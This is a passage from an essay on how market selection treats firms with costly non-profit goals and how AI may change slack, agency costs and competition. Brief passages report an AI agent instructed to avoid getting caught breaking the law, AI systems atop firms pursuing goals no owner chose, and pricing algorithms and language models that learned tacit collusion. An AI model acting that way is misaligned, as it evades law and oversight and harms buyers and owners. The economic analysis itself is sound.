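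In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) model an economy where each firm has one owner and can grow only from the earnings that the owner leaves in it. Profit-maximizing firms drive out the others in this model if the owners are equally patient and the maximizers' returns are consistently higher. If patience differs, survival depends on the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, the weight the owner puts on next year's consumption compared with this year's.

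Suppose an ordinary firm turns each dollar into 1.08 dollars over a year and its owner has a discount factor of 0.94, for a product of 1.015. A second firm spends money on a goal other than profit and turns each dollar into only 1.05 dollars, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.97, for a product of 1.019. If those numbers hold, the second firm eventually takes over, because its more patient owner reinvests enough to make up for the cost of the goal. A family that accepts a 4 percent return where other investors want 6 percent may therefore be in a stronger position than the returns alone suggest.

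Outside investors weaken selection further, because a firm can survive as long as they believe in it and have money to invest. Blume and Easley found that investors with mistaken expectations about profit can sometimes grow richer and keep funding firms that don't maximize profit.

A goal other than profit can even help a firm outcompete its rivals, if the firm is large enough to affect the market price. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm can give up some profit and reduce its profit-maximizing rivals' profits by more. For example, suppose two firms each make 30 units a day at a cost of 10 per unit and sell them at 40, so that each earns 900. Every extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. If one firm makes 40 units to keep its whole workforce busy, the price drops to 30, and that firm earns 800 while its rival earns 600. If the rival then cuts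 back to 25 units, it earns 625 and the first firm earns 1,000. Selection in concentrated industries may thus favor goals that make a firm bigger, such as employment or prestige, over goals that only make it more expensive to run.

Market conditions can determine whether a goal is costly. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) describe industries where the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest, but they warn that the ranking of firms' policies by profit may change with conditions. A company that refuses to lay people off has higher costs during a recession but a trained workforce when orders return. If recessions are short, it may never fall far enough behind to fail.

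Economists have paid less attention to these qualifications than to Friedman's essay. Winter described the selection argument as an informal crutch for theories that assume optimizing firms in *Competition and Selection* (1987). Hodgson noted in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that people still often quote Friedman's essay to defend the maximizing assumption, while fewer know Winter's critique.

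Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the selection argument to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies to adopt whichever systems work best, and companies and countries that resist to lose to those that don't. He compares an AI agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better. Obeying the law is a costly goal in this example. Winter's worry about stable behavior is weaker for AI systems than for human organizations, because software can make exact copies of itself.

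### Virtue in a perfect market

In *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, Baumol and Blackman (1991) argue that perfect competition prevents firms from voluntarily doing good when it raises their costs. They expected it to reduce product quality as well. In the earlier example, once the price has fallen to 86, a firm that spends 1 a unit on cleaning its waste water must either charge 87 and lose its customers or charge 86 and lose its investors. If a law made every firm clean its water, however, the price would rise to 87 and no firm would suffer for doing it.

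The argument is nearly a tautology, because economists define perfect competition as a state in which no firm can act differently. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, makes this objection and adds that perfect competition doesn't exist. Its example is PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, whose staff worked themselves to exhaustion trying to beat each other until the companies merged in 2000. This is a good example against Baumol, though a merger won't reassure anyone who also worries about monopoly.

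Another reply accepts that competition may become intense. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, found that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. A supplier who cuts a corner can take more customers from rivals in a more competitive market, but earns less from each one. Suppose that cutting a corner wins one extra customer at a margin of 20 when competition is weak, and ten extra customers at a margin of 2 when it is intense. The supplier gains 20 either way, so more competition needn't make the temptation any stronger.

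Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organizations because intense competition may lower their standards, and they suggest that both may need protection. A standard that costs 3 a unit produces a loss if the margin is only 2. So Baumol's conclusion holds for the firms with the most expensive principles, and the AI argument is mainly about those firms.

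### How fast a costly goal disappears

The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population, gives a rough speed for all of this. When economists apply it to an industry, each firm's market share grows in proportion to its cost advantage over the average:

ds/dt = b × s × (C − c)

Here s is the firm's market share, c is its cost per unit and C is the industry's average cost per unit, weighted by market share. Costs are measured relative to an ordinary firm's, so an ordinary firm has a cost of 1 and a mission-driven firm, whose goal adds 3 per cent, has a cost of 1.03. The selection intensity, b, measures how strongly market shares respond to cost differences. If b is 1, a firm with costs 1 per cent below average increases its share by 1 per cent a year, for example from 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent. If b is 5, its share rises to 10.5 per cent.

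The average cost affects every firm equally, so it drops out of a comparison between the two kinds of firm. If g is the cost gap between them, the ratio of mission-driven to ordinary firms' sales shrinks at a rate of b × g and halves about every 0.69 / (b × g) years. With a gap of 3 per cent, the ratio halves in about 23 years when b is 1 and 4.6 years when b is 5.

When the ratio halves, the mission-driven firms' market share falls by less than half. If the two kinds of firm start with half the market each, the mission-driven firms have a third of the market after 23 years and a fifth after 46. Goals last much longer when almost every firm in an industry shares them. If ordinary firms start with only 1 per cent of the market, they need about 153 years to reach half of it when b is 1, and about 31 years when b is 5.

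These figures assume that customers don't care about the goal, that nobody outside the firm subsidizes it, and that the gap stays the same. They also assume the conditions in Winter's objection, because firms in the model never change their behavior and low costs always lead to growth.

### What AI could change

AI might reduce all costs in the same proportion. If it halves them, an ordinary firm's costs go from 100 to 50 and a mission-driven firm's go from 103 to 51.5. The gap is still 3 per cent, so the mission disappears no faster than before.

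But some goals are expensive because they require doing things the old way. Suppose the mission-driven firm's extra 3 pays for keeping a person at the counter. If AI halves every other cost, an ordinary firm spends 50 and the mission-driven one spends 53, so the gap doubles to 6 per cent and competition removes the mission-driven firm in half the time. This resembles Baumol's better-known "cost disease", which makes live music and teaching more expensive relative to manufactured goods as factories become more productive.

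AI could also shrink the gap. If the 3 had been spent on checking suppliers for child labor, AI might do that for 0.5, and the goal would last three times as long.

| Change in costs | Ordinary firm | Mission-driven firm | Gap | Years to halve, b = 1 | Years to halve, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 103 | 3% | 23 | 4.6 |
| All costs halve | 50 | 51.5 | 3% | 23 | 4.6 |
| Other costs halve, the goal still costs 3 | 50 | 53 | 6% | 12 | 2.3 |
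| Other costs halve, the goal costs 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 1% | 69 | 14 |

The table assumes that market shares respond to percentage differences in cost. If buyers compared prices in dollars instead, the gap between 50 and 53 would be the same 3 dollars as before AI, so the person at the counter would be in no more danger. If all costs halved, the gap would shrink to 1.5 dollars and the goal would last twice as long. Percentages are probably the better guide for goods that people buy more of as they get cheaper, and dollars for something they buy once a year.

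AI could also make firms more alike, but this has no effect in the replicator model. If costs vary as much among mission-driven firms as among ordinary ones, the ratio between the two groups shrinks at b × g, however wide the variation is. Similarity matters only if there is a survival threshold, a cost level above which a firm fails outright.

Suppose a firm fails when its cost exceeds the price. Ordinary firms' costs follow a normal distribution with an average of 100, and the price is half a standard deviation above that average, so 31 per cent of ordinary firms fail. If a goal adds 3 to every mission-driven firm's cost, 36 per cent of those firms fail when the standard deviation is 20, and 54 per cent fail when it is 5.

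| Standard deviation of costs | Price | Ordinary firms that fail | Mission-driven firms that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 31% | 36% |
| 5 | 102.5 | 31% | 54% |
| 5 | 110 | 2% | 8% |

When costs vary widely, a 3 per cent handicap is small compared with the gap between well-run and badly run firms, and many mission-driven firms survive because they are efficient in other ways. When costs vary little, the average mission-driven firm has a cost of 103 and sells at 102.5, so it loses money. If firms drew new costs every few years and faced the same test again, the ratio of mission-driven to ordinary firms would halve after about eight tests with a standard deviation of 20, but after fewer than two with a standard deviation of 5.

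In the last row of the table, firms become more alike but the price stays at 110, and nearly all of them survive, including 92 per cent of the mission-driven ones. Greater similarity threatens costly goals only if the price also falls towards the average cost. This would happen if the market had room for only about 69 per cent of the ordinary firms however similar they became. It is still unclear whether AI makes firms more alike.

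### How strong selection has been

The numbers above depend heavily on b. In an industry where b is 0.1, the ratio of mission-driven to ordinary firms would take 231 years to halve. The best evidence that b has been low is that badly run firms are so common.

*What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th with the same measured inputs. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this implies a standard deviation of about 25 per cent, so the 20 per cent in the example above is not too high. A mission that costs a firm 3 per cent is easy to miss among differences this large.

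If selection is strong, productivity gaps this large should drive the weaker plants out of business. If b were 1, the weaker plant's sales relative to the stronger one's would halve every 13 months and be close to zero after ten years. Yet researchers keep finding the same spread, partly because plants change places. Syverson reported that a typical plant's productivity advantage shrinks by 20 to 40 per cent a year. The data also mix real efficiency with measurement error. But a mission-driven firm's handicap doesn't fade, and selection that looks weak against temporary differences might be stronger against permanent ones.

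A firm's survival also depends on more than its efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American plants that made simple products such as bread, coffee and concrete, which let them separate the price a plant charged from the amount it produced. They found that survival depended on profitability, and that demand for a plant's products mattered more than its physical efficiency. A bakery with loyal customers can thus survive with higher costs than the replicator equation implies, even if their loyalty has nothing to do with its mission.

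Selection also appears to have weakened in the decades before generative AI, at least on one measure. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked why American workers were moving between firms less than they used to. They found that firms had become slower to hire when their productivity rose and slower to shrink when it fell. Productivity shocks had become more varied, so greater stability did not explain the decline. In the models above, these changes correspond to a lower b and a wider spread of costs, both of which would make costly goals safer.

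However, they measure growth by employment, and b concerns market share. A very productive company can take its rivals' customers without hiring many people. Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales have shifted towards the most productive firms in each industry, perhaps because buyers have become more sensitive to price and quality. If so, b could have risen, with customers leaving costly firms more quickly, over the same period in which Decker and colleagues found that jobs became slower to move.

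In legal scholarship, *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021) connects public pressure on companies to pursue social goals with weak competition, and finds that much, but not all, of the evidence supports the connection. It notes that economists disagree about whether competition in the United States has declined sharply, but each explanation it considers implies that rents have risen. Higher rents give companies more money for purposes other than profit and give people more reason to fight over it.

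*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes several ways that even strong selection may fail to remove the firms one would expect. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competition among organizations took a very long time to settle, and weaker ones often survived if they had gained a foothold early. Barnett found that large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so the large survivors tend to be weaker competitors than the small ones. A mission-driven firm that is already large therefore has some protection that a new one with the same costs would lack. It could lose part of that protection if AI makes it easier for small firms to challenge large ones, even if the cost of its mission stays the same.

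## What AI does to inefficiency inside organizations

According to premise 4, AI will remove the inefficiency behind much of the variation in costs between firms. This is plausible for a single task, since software can now find a billing error or draft a contract faster than most people. But each person inside an organization has some slack, and many will use AI to protect or increase it.

### Who holds the slack

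Workers control some of the slack in the form of unsupervised time and judgment. A repairman who finishes a job early can fix the tenant's lamp or nap in the van, and his employer will never know which. AI makes supervision cheaper because software can review every call recording and vehicle log, while a human supervisor has time for only a few. If the firm replaces the worker with software, the unsupervised time disappears.

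But workers can gain slack if they start using AI before their employer does. Someone who writes a report in one hour instead of four, and tells nobody, has three hours free. This may be common. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) cites a survey in which about 40 per cent of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while staff at over 90 per cent were using personal AI tools for work.

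Managers have slack to favor certain projects because head office rarely knows what a project should cost or earn. An AI system could compare a proposal with hundreds of old ones and show that a manager's forecasts never come true. In Cheng, Hong and Shue's model of corporate giving, the 2003 tax cut raised a manager's effective stake by 31 per cent. Using AI to raise η, the monitoring term, from 1 to about 1.6 would have the same effect for shareholders.

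AI also helps managers argue for their projects. Fahn and colleagues mention research on job applications in which AI-assisted cover letters won more callbacks but became a less reliable sign of the applicant's quality. The same could happen to business cases, with every pet project backed by a well-argued document that head office has no time to read. AI spending can itself be a pet project, and few boards want to be seen refusing it.

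The rest of the slack is waste that nobody chose, such as a factory employing 110 people for a job that 100 could do. AI could find this waste by comparing a firm's methods with the best in use elsewhere, and there may be a lot of it. In *Conditional Gains*, Kazakis (2025) scored US companies against the best performers, which get a 1, and the average company scored 0.34. Some of that gap is probably not waste. Companies with higher markups scored better, so the measure seems to reflect prices as well as good management.

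Kazakis found no overall link between a company's score and its share of AI-skilled workers, but did find one among companies with low markups. Perhaps their competitors gave them more reason to use the technology well. If so, AI removes waste first from the firms least sheltered from competition, and a comfortable monopolist may keep its 110 people for some time.

AI can also create unintended waste. *ИИ может добавлять работы* ("AI may add work"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a survey of 1,150 American workers. In the month before the survey, 40 per cent had received AI-made material that was too thin to use. These recipients estimated that checking and redoing it took nearly two hours each time. According to the article, the survey doesn't show a net loss, because the researchers didn't measure how much time the senders saved or how much rework there was before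 AI.

### How AI can raise agency costs

Fahn and colleagues show how AI could increase agency costs while making each worker more productive. Their model has one firm and one worker. Careful work always succeeds, while minimal work succeeds only some of the time. The firm can see the result but not the effort, so it can reward only success, and it can't fine the worker for failure.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the firm. Careful work costs the worker 30 in effort and minimal work costs 10, but minimal work succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. In another job, the worker would be better off by 10 after allowing for effort. (The numbers are made up, but the steps follow the paper.)

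The firm first works out the cheapest way to get minimal work. A flat wage of 20 covers the worker's effort and matches the other job. The firm expects to earn 60 from the work, so it expects a profit of 40.

To get careful work, the firm has to pay a bonus for success that makes care worthwhile. At a bonus of w, careful work leaves the worker with w − 30 and minimal work leaves 0.6w − 10. Care is at least as attractive once w reaches 50. In general, when this condition sets the pay, the bonus is

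w = (cost of careful work − cost of minimal work) / (1 − q)

where q is the chance that minimal work succeeds. At 50, the firm's profit is 50 and the worker gets 20, which is 10 more than the other job offers. The firm gives up this extra 10 because it can't see effort. It still prefers careful work, since 50 is more than 40. Fahn and colleagues call this a good job, meaning one with responsibility, discretion and decent pay.

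Then the worker gets an AI tool. Fahn and colleagues assume that it makes minimal work much easier but careful work only a little easier, citing studies of writing and customer support in which weaker performers gained the most. Suppose the cost of careful work falls from 30 to 28 and that of minimal work from 10 to 4. At the old bonus of 50, the worker now gets 22 from careful work and 26 from minimal work, and so stops being careful. The firm would have to raise the bonus to 60 to get careful work again, which would cut its profit to 40. Paying 14 for minimal work leaves a profit of 46, so the firm does that and redesigns the job around narrow, standard tasks.

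| Arrangement | Pay | Firm's profit | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, no AI | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Minimal work, no AI | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Careful work, with AI | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| Minimal work, with AI | 14 | 46 | 10 |
| Careful work, with AI, firm can see effort | 38 | 62 | 10 |

Although the tool made every kind of work easier, the firm's profit has fallen from 50 to 46 and the worker's gain from 20 to 10. The firm might prefer that nobody had the tool, but it can't easily stop a worker from secretly using a chatbot, and at any given pay the worker is better off using it.

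The result depends on what other jobs are available. If the worker could get 35 elsewhere instead of 10, the firm would have to pay well anyway, so it would keep the good job, and its profit would rise from 35 to 37. Fahn and colleagues also model a labor market with many firms. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, so workers have worse alternatives and even more firms switch to bad jobs. Under some conditions, total employment also falls.

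The last row of the table shows the case where AI also lets the firm see effort. The firm can then demand careful work, pay only what is needed to keep the worker, and take the whole benefit. The worker loses the extra 10 whether AI makes effort easier to see or makes careful work too expensive to pay for, but the firm's profit rises in the first case and falls in the second. A firm with good monitoring might get both the care and the savings. I expect Fahn and colleagues' result to be closer to the truth in work where care is hard to see even in the records, such as judging whether a tenant is unwell.

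There is little evidence yet that jobs are changing in this way. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found no detectable average effect of AI on whether workers said that technology had added or removed tasks in their jobs. This is only a partial test because the worker in the model can keep the same tasks but lose discretion over how to do them. Better evidence would be a fall in performance pay or narrower pay differences among people in the same job, both of which Fahn and colleagues predict.

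### Whether faster work makes a more efficient firm

Programmers adopted AI early and leave records of each step of their work, so they are a good group for finding gains that reach the firm. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers to count pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for approval before they become part of the product. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

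Their more cautious estimate, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Output rose slowly as each developer got more practice, and the announcement itself had little effect. Developers gained far more from AI when working on newer code. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. The company did not limit AI use, so He and colleagues think other firms would probably see smaller gains.

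The company's reviewers couldn't keep up once each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that people commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while AI programs came to review 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, though that measure would miss many defects. Reviewers have lost much of the say they had in what goes into the product. This looks like the move to minimal work in Fahn and colleagues' model, but overload is a simpler explanation than pay.

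Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, developers saved 180 per cent more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more finished versions. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

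Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to check the code, decide what to launch and launch it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows at 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. To get a feel for this, take a single stage of production in which both inputs matter equally:

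output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the code that arrives at this stage and H is the human work on it, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, output rises by 24 per cent. If A rises without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent in total. Once A reaches 2.8, the firm therefore gains almost nothing from faster coding and would do better to hire another reviewer or find an AI system it trusts to review.

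Surveys of whole firms find even smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly around the end of 2025. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is less than half the 3 per cent cost of the mission-driven firm's goal in the earlier examples, and tiny compared with the usual productivity differences between firms.

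The consultancy McKinsey ran its survey later, in May and June 2026, when AI agents were much better. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from companies with over a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. Yet only 37 per cent of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Eighty per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.

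The missing gains could have gone to several places. Workers may be keeping the time they save, in which case AI has so far increased their slack. The time may also be going into checking and rework. Some of the money is going to AI suppliers, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. At the software company, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Customers may also be getting some of the gains through lower prices. Self-reported answers can't separate these possibilities, and people are not very good judges of their own productivity.

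Other company data roughly match the surveys. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) doesn't consistently find higher revenue per employee at large US companies that use more AI. Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* reports an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins rose at the seven biggest technology companies and stayed flat at the rest of the S&P 500. Exame's *IA ainda não mostra ganhos claros fora das gigantes, diz consultoria* (2026) argues that such a comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. It also cites a calculation by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that US output per hour has grown 2.5 per cent a year since 2023, up from 1.5 per cent between 2005 and 2022. The bank left open how much of this was due to AI.

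The best evidence on the other side comes from *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which measured how many AI-skilled people US companies employed. It found that AI investment went with faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before, which fits Kazakis's result from older data. According to the University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a company with AI investment substantially (one standard deviation) above average gained about one percentage point of extra growth a year between 2018 and 2024, and the gains took several years to build up. Babina and colleagues trace them to organization capital, the lasting know-how that a company builds into its systems and routines.

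I find this a fairly convincing reason to expect larger effects later. A point a year adds up to 6 per cent over six years, and companies that learned slowly with older AI may learn faster with agents that can do whole jobs. This also suggests firms will become less alike before they become more alike. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) raises the same possibility, because larger firms with more software, data and know-how tend to adopt AI earlier and may be better at using it. Most companies seem to be at an early stage. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that they had given staff the tools but hadn't worked out what to do next.

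Premise 4 is therefore only weakly true so far. AI has sped up many tasks, but in most firms it hasn't yet removed much inefficiency that shows up in the accounts, and it has added some. That could change within a few years if AI gets good enough to do the checking as well.

### From staff to owners

If AI does eventually find most of the slack inside a firm, the room for choice moves up the organization, usually to the owner, as with the monopolist that installed excellent monitoring.

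Suppose a company employs 200 people to repair rented homes, and each spends about half an hour a day on things nobody ordered, such as fixing a lamp, checking on a tenant who seems confused, or sleeping in the van. A new AI scheduling system finds all of this time, which adds up to 100 hours a day, or the work of about twelve people.

If the company belongs to a family that founded it to help older people stay in their homes, the family can use those hours for the same purpose. It might hire a dozen people to visit tenants who live alone, and the tenants could well get more help than before, since none of the time would go to naps. But the repairers knew whom to help because they were in the tenants' kitchens. The new visitors will rely on records, which may not show that somebody has stopped eating. The help also becomes a line in the budget, which a less interested heir could cut far more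 easily than anyone could have changed 200 people's habits.

If an investment fund owns the company and wants the highest return, it will fill the half hours with more repairs or employ twelve fewer people. Tenants may benefit from faster boiler repairs, but no one checks on them any more. The fund had the same money as the family and could also have spent it on visits, but it chose not to, much as the new owners of the nursing homes chose not to spend theirs on daily care.

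The repairers lose discretion and the owner gains it, so I don't think it makes sense to ask only whether "the organization" has more or less. Before the system arrived, 200 people each had a small say in what the company was for, though not all of them used it well. Afterwards, what the company does beyond its contracts depends on one family or one fund. An owner who cares about tenants can do more good than before, but tenants have less protection against an owner who doesn't.

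The slack doesn't always reach the owners. In a large listed company with scattered shareholders, the chief executive may see the new figures first and decide what to do with them, unless shareholders use similar tools to monitor the chief executive. Some staff can also refuse to give up their slack. Fahn and colleagues point out that German works councils, which represent employees, have legal rights to be consulted about new technology and, in some cases, to share in the decision. In their model, when a switch to bad jobs raises profit, the firm gains less than the worker loses, so it can't profitably buy the worker's agreement.

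The family's new power also depends on keeping the savings. If rival repair companies install the same system and bid lower for the next contract, the family may have to match their price, and the twelve visitors could be the first cut.

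## Whether AI makes competition between firms harder

A rival repair company would undercut the family only if it could win the contract and still cover its costs. Premise 5 is that AI will produce this kind of bidding in most industries, until prices have fallen by more than firms have saved. AI could do this by making it cheaper to start a rival firm, easier to copy a good one, or quicker to find a better offer. But AI could also weaken competition, because it costs money to install and lets sellers respond to each other's prices within minutes.

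### New rivals and quick imitators

To bid against the family, a newcomer needs people who can fix boilers and an office that can price jobs, schedule visits and answer tenants. If AI can do most of the office work, two plumbers could bid for a contract that used to need a staff of ten. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs consider what would happen to companies if AI surpassed people at most kinds of thinking. Start-ups would need less money and have no old routines to replace, whereas a large firm would have to rebuild its processes while running them. But any organization that a lone founder could build this way would soon face competitors using the same cheap AI, so the entrants would struggle to make a profit too. The chapter is a research agenda and tests none of this. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when it came out.

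AI has already made it fairly easy to write a plausible business plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) randomly picked ten plans from applications to a European start-up accelerator, five accepted and five rejected, and had GPT-3.5 write a version of each. Investors were at least as interested in the AI versions as in the plans of entrepreneurs the accelerator had admitted. Newer models probably write better plans. But ten plans is a tiny sample, and nobody ran the businesses that the AI proposed.

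If every firm gets its advice from the same AI, good strategy may no longer give any of them an advantage. Csaszar and colleagues think that advantage might then come from resources nobody else has, or from constant innovation, or might disappear. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long it would take AI to uncover a competitor's valuable know-how. The extra profit from a better method lasts only until rivals work it out, so a company that spends this profit on supporting a town would have to keep finding new advantages.

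AI could also make imitation more selective. With good data on enough firms, an AI system might be able to identify which of a successful rival's habits were worth copying. Costly habits would then no longer spread by accident, as they could among Alchian's imitators.

### Buyers who compare every offer

Chatterji and colleagues point out that an AI shopper wouldn't tire of bargain hunting, and they expect firms' margins to shrink if AI makes prices easier to compare. How much margins shrink depends on how many buyers use such a tool.

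Suppose a firm has costs of 80 and a price of 100, and a rival cuts its price. Buyers who compare offers will leave unless the firm matches the cut, but matching also lowers the price for buyers who never compare and would have stayed at 100. If 10 per cent of buyers compare, holding the price earns 20 on each of the other 90 per cent, or 18 per original customer, so matching is more profitable only while the rival's price is above 98. If half of buyers compare, matching is more profitable down to 90. At 70 per cent, it is more profitable down to 86, where the firm has no slack left.

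Inattentive buyers lose this protection if the firm can tell the two groups apart. It could then offer 86 to buyers whose software is comparing prices and 100 to everyone else. The 30 per cent of buyers who still pay 100 would each give it slack of 14, or an average of 4.2 a unit across all buyers. A firm that uses AI to recognize loyal customers could therefore use the higher prices they pay to fund some of its goals other than profit.

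Chatterji and colleagues give no price data, and the effect will probably vary widely between markets. People may be willing to let software choose a phone charger but not a dentist. Even a capable agent won't push bread prices down if its owner has told it to buy from the usual bakery.

### Copying a whole company

Cheaper entry and better-informed buyers would intensify a kind of competition that already exists. A more radical claim is that selection among companies has barely worked so far, and that AI could make it work properly.

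The first half of this claim comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies vary a lot and the worst ones fail, but evolution also needs reproduction, and a company can't produce another company like itself. When it spins off a division, the new firm may lack whatever made the parent good. An acquired firm tends to keep its own character, and even the parent changes as it grows and its founder leaves. Branwen argues that this is why large differences in efficiency persist, and why today's companies aren't all descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago.

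Branwen adds that companies learn very little from failure. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions, but the market ultimately tests them all together, by whether the firm goes bankrupt. Nobody can be sure whether the cause was the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a change in regulations. This uncertainty helps costly goals survive. If a firm goes bankrupt after keeping a plant open for the sake of a town, its competitors can't easily tell whether the plant was the cause.

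In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies staffed entirely by AI that can do almost anything a person can. Such a company could copy a team that works well, including its judgment and unwritten know-how, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace middle managers and review every product decision. An owner could reproduce a successful organization almost exactly, and Patel expects selection to act on these firms much faster than on human ones. He calls the essay loose speculation and is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

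Branwen's claim seems a bit too strong, since restaurant chains open new branches by copying existing ones quite closely. But each new branch still needs new people to carry out the copied routines. The firms Patel describes would skip hiring and training, which are among the main things that stop an efficient firm from expanding quickly. Market shares in the replicator equation would then respond more strongly to cost differences, so a goal that raises a firm's costs would disappear sooner.

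Exact copying might help a costly goal survive, because a founder could build a commitment to it into every copy and no later manager would quietly drop it. But the commitment would still cost money, and a rival could copy everything except the commitment.

Patel also asks why a firm that can copy any worker would pay another firm's markup, but he doesn't think the first fully automated company will inevitably take over the whole economy. Following Branwen, he argues that a company's internal plans need an outside test, such as profit and loss, or they will drift away from what customers want. He does expect firms to become much larger. Once labor is easy to copy, he expects firms' advantage to come from data and intellectual property. General Motors could copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but not the millions of hours of driving on which Tesla trained its software.

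Such firms might compete fiercely for a few years, leaving a winner with a lot of slack. Patel expects conflicts of interest to disappear inside the firm but grow between shareholders and the AI systems at the top, which would know everything while shareholders knew almost nothing. The winner's slack might then go to goals that no owner chose.

### Algorithms that keep prices up

Software that helps buyers compare prices also helps rivals watch them. Suppose two firms each sell 500 units a day at 100, each unit costs 80, and all buyers compare offers. Each firm earns 10,000 a day. If one cuts its price to 95, it sells all 1,000 units and earns 15,000 a day until the other matches, after which each earns 7,500. Over a year, the cut pays only if the rival takes more than about four months to respond. If the rival's algorithm responds within the hour, neither firm has any reason to cut, and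 the price stays at 100 without an agreement.

More sellers make high prices harder to sustain but don't rule them out. With ten firms sharing the same 1,000 sales, a price cut is profitable if the others take more than about two weeks to match it. People might take that long, but an algorithm wouldn't. A newcomer is a bigger threat to high prices because it has no customers yet and so no profit to lose by starting a price war. Cheap entry therefore protects buyers more here than a large number of existing sellers does.

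Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, goes further and argues that firms compete only because they can't compute well enough to collude. P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it. To collude, firms must find the most profitable joint prices, detect cheating and choose a punishment. Maymin argues that each of these tasks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. He concludes that as AI makes firms better at them, markets will move from competition through intermittent price wars to stable collusion. In the meantime, firms with AI would collude among themselves and earn monopoly profits, while those without it would still charge competitive prices.

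The theory rests on six assumptions. Firms sell different products at costs that are easy to calculate. Demand has many possible states, which firms can't observe directly, and sales include random noise. Firms see each other's prices and quantities afterwards. The last assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell cheating from a change in demand much better than a coin toss. Maymin argues that this is true of almost all demand patterns, but assuming it comes close to assuming the result.

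The assumption that firms can see each other's prices causes more trouble. They could agree on a fixed set of prices and notice at once if anyone departed from it, without solving any hard problem. Maymin defines the collusive outcome as such a set, so the theorem doesn't seem to support the title. The numbers in his two-firm example are also wrong. With the demand he specifies, the competitive price when demand is high is about 7.33, not the 5 he gives.

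An older and weaker argument still holds. George Stigler argued in 1964 that the main difficulty in collusion is detecting secret price cuts, and AI could make detection easier. Maymin cites several studies in which something like this has already happened. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning algorithms in simulated markets learned on their own to keep prices high by punishing cuts, and Fish and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary language models also set high prices without being told to collude. In German petrol retailing, margins rose by 9 per cent after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, according to Assad and colleagues (2024).

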